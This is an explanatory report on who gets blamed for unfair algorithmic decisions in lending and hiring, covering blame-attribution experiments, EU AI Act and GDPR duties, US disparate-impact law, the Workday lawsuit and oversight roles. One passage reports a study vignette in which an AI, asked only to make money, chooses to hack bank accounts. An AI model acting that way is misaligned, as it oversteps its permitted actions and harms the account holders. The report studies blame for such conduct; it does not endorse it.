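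These results also suggest that people may give a company more credit for choosing to make its software fair than for the fair result. In study 4, participants knew only that an algorithm had rated women highly. In the 2026 experiments, participants knew that the company had given up some accuracy to treat people equally, so they could see a motive. A direct test would compare a company that chose a fairness tool with one whose staff achieved the same result, but the 2026 experiments did not include human decision-makers.

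### The person who followed the advice

So far, these studies have been about companies. The loan officer would want to know whether people blame her less for an unfair rejection if the software recommended it.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes experiments on apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, even though they expected AI to be less accurate in such decisions. They held the person about as responsible as when a human adviser had contributed. The summary doesn't give the size of the reduction in responsibility.

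Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* seems to find the opposite. In one experiment, 130 Americans eligible for jury service read about a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault. An adviser recommended bail of $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man couldn't pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. The adviser was an AI for half the participants and a human expert for the others.

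Participants rated who was at fault on a slider from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser). They put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI (average 38) than when it was a human expert (average 47). Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias", after a player dropping a ball that a teammate hands over.

In a related experiment, drivers looked much like moral crumple zones. Their semi-autonomous cars had handed control back to them before an accident, and the average on a similar slider was only 13. The average hardly changed when the other end of the slider named the car's developers (12) or the company that created the AI (15) instead of the AI. Each version had only 30 participants, but the differences from an equal split were very large.

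It is less clear that participants treated the judge unfairly. She had a duty to review the case and the power to set a lower bail. If an AI can't bear moral responsibility, as Porter and colleagues hold, there is also good reason to blame her more than when a human expert gave the same advice. However, participants couldn't use the slider to blame the court that adopted the system or the company that built it, so they may have assigned some of that blame to the judge.

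Avery then repeated the bail experiment with 80 people and told half of them about research on how badly people perform when a machine hands them a decision. Those who were told averaged 49, and the others averaged 38. This could be useful in a courtroom, but the first group was told plainly that such handovers set people up to fail, so some of them may simply have given the answer this suggested.

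In an earlier bail study by Lima and colleagues, however, participants blamed an AI about as much as a person doing the same job and held it equally liable. The study comprised two experiments with 200 people each and covered both advisers and decision-makers. Participants distinguished between humans and AI mainly in what they expected beforehand. They expected people more than AI to protect defendants' rights and prevent new offences. They wanted both to justify their decisions.

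The judge's share of the blame rose in Avery's experiment, which is puzzling if people blame an AI adviser as much as a human one. The difference may be partly because Lima and colleagues asked about each adviser separately, while Avery's participants had to divide the fault. The cases also differed, as Avery's participants read about suspected racial bias, for which motive may matter more, while those in the other study judged whether bail decisions had violated a defendant's rights or led to another offence. No experiment has yet compared these explanations.

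### How total blame can fall while a person's share rises

The MIT and Avery results can both be true, just as an officer's share of the responsibility can rise while she feels less responsible. In this invented example, people give the judge and the adviser separate ratings from 0 to 100.

| | Judge | Adviser | Total | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 80 | – | 80 | 100% |
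| Human adviser | 60 | 53 | 113 | 53% |
| AI adviser | 60 | 37 | 97 | 62% |

The judge gets 60 points of blame whether her adviser is a human expert or an AI, which matches the MIT result. Her share of the total is larger with the AI, as Avery found, only because the AI gets less blame than the human expert. Total blame is 113 with the human expert and 97 with the AI, so her share rises from 53% to 62%.

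In the same example, people who can answer for the decision receive 80 points of blame when the judge decides alone and 113 when she has a human adviser, but only 60 when she has an AI adviser. With the AI adviser, another 37 points go to the software, which can't apologise, pay compensation or be fired. This matters less if people also blame those who built or bought the software.

### Blame for developers and for those who give instructions

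People seem to blame developers when given the option. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people across three studies how much they blamed an AI, its developers and its users for harmful decisions. Participants blamed developers and users heavily. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine.

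The researchers also tested whether explanations of the AI's decisions affected blame. Simple explanations made no difference. But when the explanation showed that the AI had relied on something like race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI.

Suppose a bank uses the cut-offs of 600 for group A and 570 for group B, rejects someone in group A with a score of 590, and truthfully explains that a person in group B with the same score would have got the loan. That sounds like discrimination, even though the lower cut-off is meant to make lending fairer. If people react as they did in the experiment, they will blame both the bank and the software company more for this clear explanation than for a vague one. Both companies would then have a reason to keep the correction quiet, which would make it harder for applicants to challenge.

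How a manager gives instructions may also affect how much people blame her. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the system to make money, and it chose the method itself, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74.

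In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that onlookers might also blame people less when their instructions are vague. A lending director who sets the software to maximise profit might get less blame than one who orders it to reject more people in group A, even if both know what will happen. But nothing in Carro and Lagnado's story suggested that the user who asked for money expected a crime, so people might judge the first director more harshly if they learned that she knew the consequences.

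Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. This supports the worry about Avery's slider. The same worry may apply to the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, which used a similar slider with no place for a developer.

### Credit when the advice works

When a fairness tool succeeds, people have to decide whether to praise the software or the person who used it. To study how people make this kind of decision, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 participants stories about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either on or off, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100.

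People held the driver less responsible when the assistant was active, by 28 points after a crash and 43 points after a narrow escape. The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed, while the driver's rating was about the same either way. The driver and the assistant therefore shared the credit roughly equally after a success, but the driver got most of the blame after a crash, with a rating 68 points higher than the assistant's.

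Participants did this even though they described the assistant as a tool. In a follow-up study with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with a warning system without AI, and participants held an active system no more responsible for a crash than an inactive one. They still rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower when the system was active, although this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The AI label therefore clearly affected how people judged the device, but its effect on how they judged the driver is less clear.

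People may not treat a loan officer the same way. The active assistant had warned the driver, so it is reasonable to give it little blame for a crash. The closest case at the bank is one where an officer rejects a good borrower after the software recommended approval. If the software recommends the unfair rejection, people might blame it more, because its advice is the problem.

These results may be compatible with study 4, where a company got less praise when an algorithm produced the good result. Bigman and colleagues did not ask participants to praise the algorithm, so it may have received the credit that the company lost, just as the driving assistant shared the credit with the driver.

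### Comparing the studies

The findings are easier to reconcile once we see what each study compared and whom participants judged.

| Study | Compared with | Who or what people judged | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | A person doing the same job | The discrimination and the company | Outrage, praise, liability | Mostly lower, but no lower for final outrage at the company |
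| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | A human deciding alone or with a human adviser | The human decision-maker | Responsibility | Lower than alone, similar to having a human adviser |
| Avery, bail | A human adviser | Judge against adviser | Division of fault | Larger share for the judge |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human teammate | Employee against teammate | Division of responsibility | Larger share for the employee |
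| Lima and colleagues, bail | A person doing the same job | The adviser or decision-maker | Blame and duties | Similar blame, fewer duties |
| Lima and colleagues, explanations | Explanations that don't mention race or gender | AI, developers and users | Blame | A discriminatory explanation increases blame for people only |
| Carro and Lagnado | An AI that follows detailed orders | User and AI | Blame | Lower for the user if the AI chooses the method |
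| Longin and colleagues | The same assistant switched off | Driver and assistant | Responsibility | Lower for the driver; the assistant gets more credit than blame |
| Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues | A company that chooses accurate but biased software | The company | Condemnation and positive feelings | Better if it chooses the fair software |

In both studies where AI involvement worsened the person's position, participants had to divide fault or responsibility between that person and one other party. When participants rated the person separately, AI involvement usually reduced the responsibility they assigned to that person. An organisation that wants to know how people will react to an unfair decision should therefore ask about each party separately, including the provider and the organisation itself.

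None of these experiments described software that corrects a measured gap between groups in decisions that a person then approves. Participants also answered questions about strangers in short stories. A rejected applicant has more at stake than they did, and a news report would usually name a real company and interview the people it had harmed.

### What this does to incentives

Study 4 gives a rough idea of how much reputation a company could gain by becoming fairer. Subtracting criticism from praise gives one score for each kind of company:

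| | Hired few women | Hired many women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human screener | −45 | 31 | 76 |
| Algorithm | −40 | 14 | 54 |

A company that moves from the bottom of the industry to the top gains 76 points if it uses a human screener but only 54 if it uses an algorithm, about 30% less. Suppose that lowering group B's cut-off costs the bank $100,000 in profit, as in the earlier example, and that a better reputation would bring in $120,000 if loan officers closed the gap. If software closed it instead and the benefit shrank in proportion, the bank would gain about $85,000, less than the correction cost. Nobody has shown that financial benefits track reputation this closely. The figures also come from software that favoured women, so a tool that only removed a gap might improve reputation more.

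The evidence for weaker pressure after a failure is more mixed. Outrage moves people to punish organisations and can lead to boycotts, so less outrage could let discrimination continue longer. But people in study 3 ended up just as angry at the company that used software. The Norwegian technology workers in study 5 were less outraged by the algorithm, yet there was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate or try to hire more women. With only 155 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, people may want a company to put things right even when they don't suspect anyone of prejudice.

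It is also hard to predict how people would react if a tool sold as fair turned out to discriminate. In study 6, people were less outraged by the same discrimination when the software's makers had a good reputation. A fairness label might protect a bank in a similar way, even if the bank never checked whether the tool works. But Bigman and colleagues cite research in which people reacted more strongly when a company known for social responsibility behaved badly. A bank that had advertised its fair software could face the same reaction.

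The loan officer may be safest agreeing with the software. If the MIT result applies to her, people will blame her less for an unfair rejection that the software recommended than for one she decided on alone. If she overrides the software and turns out to be wrong, she may have no such protection. Albright thinks judges in Kentucky followed official recommendations for a similar reason. That difference in blame would make an officer less willing to override a recommendation, even when she has noticed that it is unfair.

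## What the law requires of providers, deployers and operators

Agreeing with the software may spare a loan officer some public blame, but it doesn't determine who is legally liable. In both Europe and the United States, the law places most duties on organisations and few on the person who signs off on the decision. The European Union divides these duties between provider and deployer in advance, while US courts mostly decide who is liable afterwards, in lawsuits over particular results.

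### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness, assesses claims for public benefits or helps judges. Most of these rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were behind schedule.

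| Rule | When it applies to a hiring or lending system |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Already applies |
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (Article 4a) | Already applies |
| Bias checks (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14), deployers' duties (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for a system already in use on that date | Only after a significant change to its design |
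| The same duties, for a system already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for systems already in use could matter more than the delay. If a private bank installs a scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't cover it until somebody significantly changes the design. It isn't clear whether adding a fairness correction would count as such a change. If it would, the bank could avoid the rules by leaving an unfair system uncorrected.

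### Sensitive data and bias checks

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and to take suitable steps against them. It doesn't name a measure of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A provider whose tool achieves equal opportunity can therefore show that it took steps against bias, but can't assume that it did enough to comply.

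To find a gap between ethnic groups, somebody has to know or estimate who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity, religion and health, though not of gender or age, which count as ordinary personal data. The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10 for providers of high-risk systems. In July the European Union moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to systems that aren't high-risk. An organisation may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

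1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits on reuse and up-to-date security measures protect the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. The organisation does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
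6. Its records explain why nothing else would have worked.

The fourth condition makes it harder for a software company to promise that its tool won't widen a gap. Ge and colleagues showed that the company would need to know how each bank's officers decided before they had the tool. If the gap is between ethnic groups, the bank seems unable to send the company those records and may have to do the analysis itself. The fifth condition requires the bank to delete the data, so if a large employer closes afterwards, the bank would have to collect the data again to find out whether the correction still works.

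Separate cut-offs raise a further problem because the bank needs to know each applicant's group for every decision, not only for a test. It would be hard to argue that this continuing use is strictly necessary if a correction during training would also close the gap. Being allowed to look at applicants' ethnicity also doesn't entitle the bank to treat them differently because of it. If separate cut-offs are direct discrimination, as Balayn and colleagues hold, the bank could measure the gap lawfully but break the law by using separate cut-offs to close it.

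Deployers may use Article 4a but don't have to. A bank that never looks for an ethnic gap doesn't breach that article, but if a gap exists, applicants could still bring a discrimination claim.

Correcting a system can also change who its provider is. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Whether new cut-offs count as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original provider planned for them when it assessed the system. If the bank becomes the provider, the original provider must still give it technical documentation and access for testing, and warn it about known limitations and ways the system can fail.

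A separate company that supplies the correction tool must agree in writing with the provider what information and help it will give. The rule exempts free, open-source tools, so a provider that builds its correction on one of the well-known fairness toolkits can't use the rule to demand help from the toolkit's developers.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties on oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier believe is the first cognitive bias named in any EU law.

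The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank that deploys a system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being used. If the bank has reason to think the system puts people's rights at risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But a bank that complies with financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the monitoring duty, even if complying never involves comparing approval rates between groups.

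Only Article 14 mentions automation bias, and it makes the provider responsible for addressing it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider is the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. Research links automation bias to the design of the screen and the information on it, which the provider controls. Research also links it to tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task and whether people have to answer for their decisions, most of which the deployer controls. For example, a software company can put a warning on a loan officer's screen, but it can't stop the bank from giving her 100 files a day.

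They therefore think courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14. If reviewers need "necessary competence, training and authority", and the Act treats automation bias as a threat to their work, deployers should have to address the causes of that bias that they can control. This reading is plausible but not explicit in the text, and no court can apply it to a lending system until the duties take effect.

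The gap may be somewhat narrower than they suggest. Article 14 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. A software company could therefore specify that no officer should review more than 40 files a day. However, Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the bank might dispute such a limit. The company also has little reason to write an instruction that makes its product more expensive to use.

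Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not meet its duty just by adding a notice about automation bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to agree, since the professionals in it followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice despite a clear warning.

Naming only automation bias could also lead providers to overcorrect. A company that fears a fine over this bias might design its system to encourage overrides, which would harm the bank and its applicants when officers reject good advice. If the advice came from a fairness tool, some of those overrides would undo the tool's correction.

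### Proving automation bias in one case

If a rejected applicant claims that the officer just followed the software, a court would look at one decision or a few. But Laux and Ruschemeier note that showing a psychological bias usually requires many decisions.

Suppose, for example, that a bank tests its officers with files from good borrowers. The officers reject 30% of them without advice and 70% when the software wrongly recommends rejection, so the advice must have caused at least 40 of every 70 rejections made with it. But if one of those rejected applicants sues, nobody can tell whether the officer would have rejected her anyway. Even if the advice did change the decision, the officer may have read the file carefully and been persuaded, which isn't automation bias.

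Re-enacting the decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on psychologists who review the conditions in which people worked. Logs would be important in such a review. If they recorded that the officer opened a 30-page file and signed the rejection nine seconds later, an expert could reasonably conclude that she hadn't checked it.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider sets its own fairness standard for a hiring system, that women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably decide that such small numbers don't show unfairness. She isn't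 bound by the provider's standard, because her job under Article 14 is to protect the candidates' rights, and EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold. A court would struggle to say whether she trusted the system too much or judged the case correctly.

These difficulties matter less if a regulator doesn't have to prove what happened in one person's mind. It could ask whether the bank gave its officers enough time and how many unfair recommendations they caught in prepared files. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the latest research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They think testing each oversight scheme might be the best approach, but they doubt lawmakers would require it everywhere, given the cost. But a large lender that handles thousands of files a month could probably afford to add a couple of hundred prepared ones.

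Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about systems that escape the high-risk rules. The Act makes exceptions for some systems that only support a human decision, and providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies. A person might still rely heavily on such a system. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to hiring and lending than to other areas, because the exceptions don't cover systems on the high-risk list that profile people, and software that scores individual applicants normally does.

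### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so a bank has to consider human review before December 2027. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank can make such decisions in some cases, for example with the applicant's explicit consent, but it then has to offer safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene.

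A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it much less safe for a bank to assume that an officer's signature keeps its decisions outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

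The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the score was decisive for the final result, even if the person who signed had the power to decide otherwise. Without this rule, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't have explained the score and the agency that produced it would have had no decision to explain.

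This ruling moves some responsibility towards the company that calculates the score, but it may not apply to every software company. SCHUFA processed the woman's data itself, while many providers sell a program that the bank runs on its own data. Laux and Ruschemeier think that in the second case the bank is normally responsible for the processing and the provider doesn't share that responsibility.

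They also argue that a bank can follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its officers might be trained, aware of automation bias and free to override the score, yet follow it in nearly every case. A fairness tool that corrects the score doesn't change this, because the officers might still follow the corrected score.

It is still unclear how much reliance is too much. Agreement rates don't show whether officers judged the files themselves, so a bank that wants to show that people make its decisions also needs to record what officers looked at and for how long. The rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments had passed.

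### The American problem with correcting by group

In the United States, the wrong kind of correction can be illegal in itself. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact, as described earlier, concerns a practice that hits one group harder, whatever its intention. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a claim has three steps:

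1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would have served the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Suppose an employer's screening software selects 30% of applicants in group A and 18% in group B. That gap could support a disparate-impact claim. If the employer closes it by lowering the cut-off for group B, a rejected applicant from group A who scored above B's new cut-off can claim disparate treatment. Title VII specifically bans using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Federal credit law also forbids treating applicants differently by race or sex. So an American bank that used a cut-off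 of 600 for one racial group and 570 for another would very probably be breaking the law, unless a narrow exception applied.

The Supreme Court dealt with a related conflict in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The court ruled against the city, holding that an employer may make a race-based decision to avoid such a claim only if it has strong evidence that it would lose. But the court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to every group.

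That distinction makes it safer to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a system that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap and applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the employer compares its current model with one that ignores breaks in employment and includes a skills test. These figures are invented, with 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Current model | Current model, B's cut-off lowered | Alternative model |
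|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Selected from group A | 300 | 300 | 280 |
| Selected from group B | 180 | 240 | 230 |
| Selection rate of B divided by that of A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Same rule for every applicant | Yes | No | Yes |

The alternative model reduces accuracy by one percentage point and narrows the gap slightly more than lowering the cut-off does. No applicant can complain that the employer held her to a different standard because of her group. Someone from group A who would have passed under the old model might still object that the employer chose the new one for racial reasons. That objection is weaker than one against separate cut-offs, especially if the employer chose the model before anybody applied.

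The legal risk therefore depends heavily on where the tool uses the group label. It is highest when the label affects each decision and lowest when engineers use it only to compare finished models. Weighting the training data falls in between, because the label influences the model but the same model then applies to everyone. How courts would treat this approach is less settled. Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts the outputs for each group, is the most reliable way to achieve equal opportunity but can also be the hardest to defend in an American court.

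If a provider searches for alternatives by training 200 models and picks the one with the smallest gap on its test data, part of the improvement will probably be luck. The provider should check that model on fresh data before telling an employer that the gap has closed. The employer should also ask which models the provider rejected and why, since an applicant who reaches the third step of a claim will want to know.

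### Federal retreat and state laws

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them the lowest enforcement priority. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, the plan to rescind parts of the employment guidelines and the new federal credit rules all followed in 2026. None of this repeals the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII, so applicants can still bring their own suits against employers. But an organisation that makes corrections by group now faces less federal pressure to reduce gaps between groups, and the same risk of a disparate-treatment claim.

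Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024. From January 2026, the amendment bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating or using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, and it requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect in October 2025. They let courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. Using a fairness tool could therefore help an employer's case in California, but could hurt it if the employer found a gap and did not act on it.

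Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered lending, housing and other important decisions as well as jobs. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026. In a December 2025 order, the president criticised the law and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A company should therefore check which version is in force before designing its compliance around the 2024 text.

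A Connecticut law has barred employers since 1 October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer there could still argue that it didn't discriminate, but it couldn't avoid liability by blaming the software.

### Can a provider be liable? Mobley v. Workday

American employment law mainly regulates employers, so it is less clear when an applicant can sue the company that made the software. Derek Mobley is testing this in a federal court in California, where he sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and similar applicants by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs, so he needed another legal basis for suing it.

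Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that in January 2024 the court found too few facts in his complaint to treat Workday as an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was an indirect employer or an employer's agent. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the agent theory. Under that theory, employers had handed Workday the job of deciding whom to reject and whom to consider further, which they would traditionally do themselves.

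Before that ruling, according to Workforce Bulletin, the judge asked both sides whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Employers who did not know what the software was doing would not have intended to discriminate. If the law covered only employers, the vendor could escape liability even though it did intend to discriminate.

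In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the new claims against Workday, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the company allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

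Workday responded that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, it wouldn't answer the disability claim, because a long illness can leave a gap in someone's career that the software could count against them. Deleting the column that records a person's group has the same problem, since other columns can still reflect group membership.

Workday is trying to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings from 10 November. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. It argues that each customer switches on and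 configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

One of its arguments relies on applicants' own statements, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone is therefore poor evidence that the software caused it. But the matching outcomes are weak evidence that the software made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants moved forward at both kinds of employer. Workday says the data exchanged in the case don't include age, so nobody has made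 that comparison.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has decided that a provider can be liable as an agent if the allegations are true. No court has yet found that Workday was an agent in fact or that its software discriminated. A win for the applicants wouldn't free the employers from liability, because the law holds both the agent and the employer it acts for liable.

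### What a fairness tool settles for each party

The loan officer has few duties under any of these laws. The AI Act places its oversight duties on the two companies, and it uses the word "operator" for companies such as providers and deployers. American appeals courts have generally held that individual employees aren't personally liable under Title VII. Her employer can still be liable if she makes a discriminatory override.

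| Party | What using a fairness tool may satisfy | What it leaves owing | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, EU | Part of the duty to find and reduce bias, from December 2027 | A design that people can oversee effectively; lawful use of sensitive data | Results by group; known limits; reasons for using sensitive data |
| Provider, US | Part of a defence to a disparate-impact claim, if everyone faces the same rule | Possible liability as the employer's agent | Alternatives it tested; results for each customer and job |
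| Deployer, EU | Part of its answer to a discrimination claim | Capable reviewers with enough time; monitoring and logs; Article 22 safeguards; a justification for any remaining gap | Approval rates before and after; time spent per file; share of prepared errors caught |
| Deployer, US | A smaller gap, and so a weaker disparate-impact claim | Equal treatment of individuals; a business reason for its criteria; state rules on notice and testing | Where the tool uses the group label; the search for alternatives; what it did about bad test results |
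| Operator | No separate legal duty in most cases | Careful review and overrides that don't discriminate | Reasons for each override; what she could see and how long she had |

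## Assigning duties and tracing an unfair result to its source

The law divides duties between companies, but each company has to decide which of its employees will carry them out. If a bank doesn't decide until somebody complains, the data team, the managers and the loan officers may all sincerely say that it was someone else's job.

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Between 2012 and 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, scored over 350,000 students to help choose whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. The rule didn't use migration background, but students with a non-European background more often fitted this description. According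 to Privacy-Web (2024), DUO never evaluated how the algorithm worked. DUO also said that nobody had warned it about discrimination, but Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports at least three warnings, from two lawyers and a student.

Although DUO's rule wasn't a fairness tool, a bank that uses one to correct its lending could fail in the same way if nobody has the job of comparing results between groups or passing on complaints.

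### Naming people before the tool goes into use

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for dividing up the work of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single decisions, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many decisions and can lead to a redesign, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In the paper's hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their ratings.

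| Person | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Warnings about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the rating, assess the applicant independently and report the problem |
| Technician | Ratings by group over time, and several fairness measures | Warn the others or stop the software |
| Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness problems, stop the software and suggest solutions |

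This division makes sense because the manager can't see a pattern across groups and the technician can't judge an individual applicant. But in the example, nobody is responsible for choosing between the fairness measures on the technician's screen. There is also no threshold for stopping the software, and since two people can stop it, each might wait for the other. Gaube and colleagues noticed a similar danger when they wrote the example down, and concluded that it needed clearer roles. They tried their template on four cases but didn't test whether it reduces harm, so an organisation should use it to find missing duties, not as proof that its oversight works.

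For the bank, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | Who | Authority | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the fairness measure | Lending director | To accept the cost in profit | Several weeks before launch | Who gains and loses loans under each option |
| Change the measure or a cut-off | Lending director, after the data team has tested the change | To instruct the data team and the provider | Enough for a test on past applications | Expected results for each group |
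| Override a recommendation | Loan officer | To approve or reject without asking a manager | Enough to read the whole file | The file and the software's known weaknesses |
| Watch results by group | Analyst outside the lending department | To obtain the data and report directly to whoever can stop the tool | A few days a month | Approval rates before and after correction and after overrides; complaints |
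| Stop the tool | Head of compliance, with a named deputy | To act without the lending director's consent | Hours, not weeks | The analyst's report and a tested fallback |

The bank should also write down acceptable grounds for an override. A good rule would require the officer to point to a fact that the software lacked or got wrong, and that a colleague could check. This would rule out many judgements of "soft" attributes. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues thought they judged these attributes better than software does. They may be right, but it is hard for anyone else to tell such a judgement from prejudice.

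It is probably better not to show the officer the original recommendation. If she can see that an applicant would have failed without the correction, she may be tempted to undo it.

The analyst needs enough independence to report bad news and enough influence for someone to act on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, similarly states that people who challenge a bank's models need expertise, independence and the standing to bring about changes. It also recommends naming who is responsible at each stage of a model's life. However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and it defines model risk as the risk of financial harm, so a bank could follow it without comparing approval rates between groups. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it probably wouldn't cover a rule like DUO's.

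### Watching groups without group data

The analyst may not know which applicants belong to which group. DUO didn't record students' migration background, so it sent its data to the national statistics office, which returned totals for each group. A private bank may not have that option.

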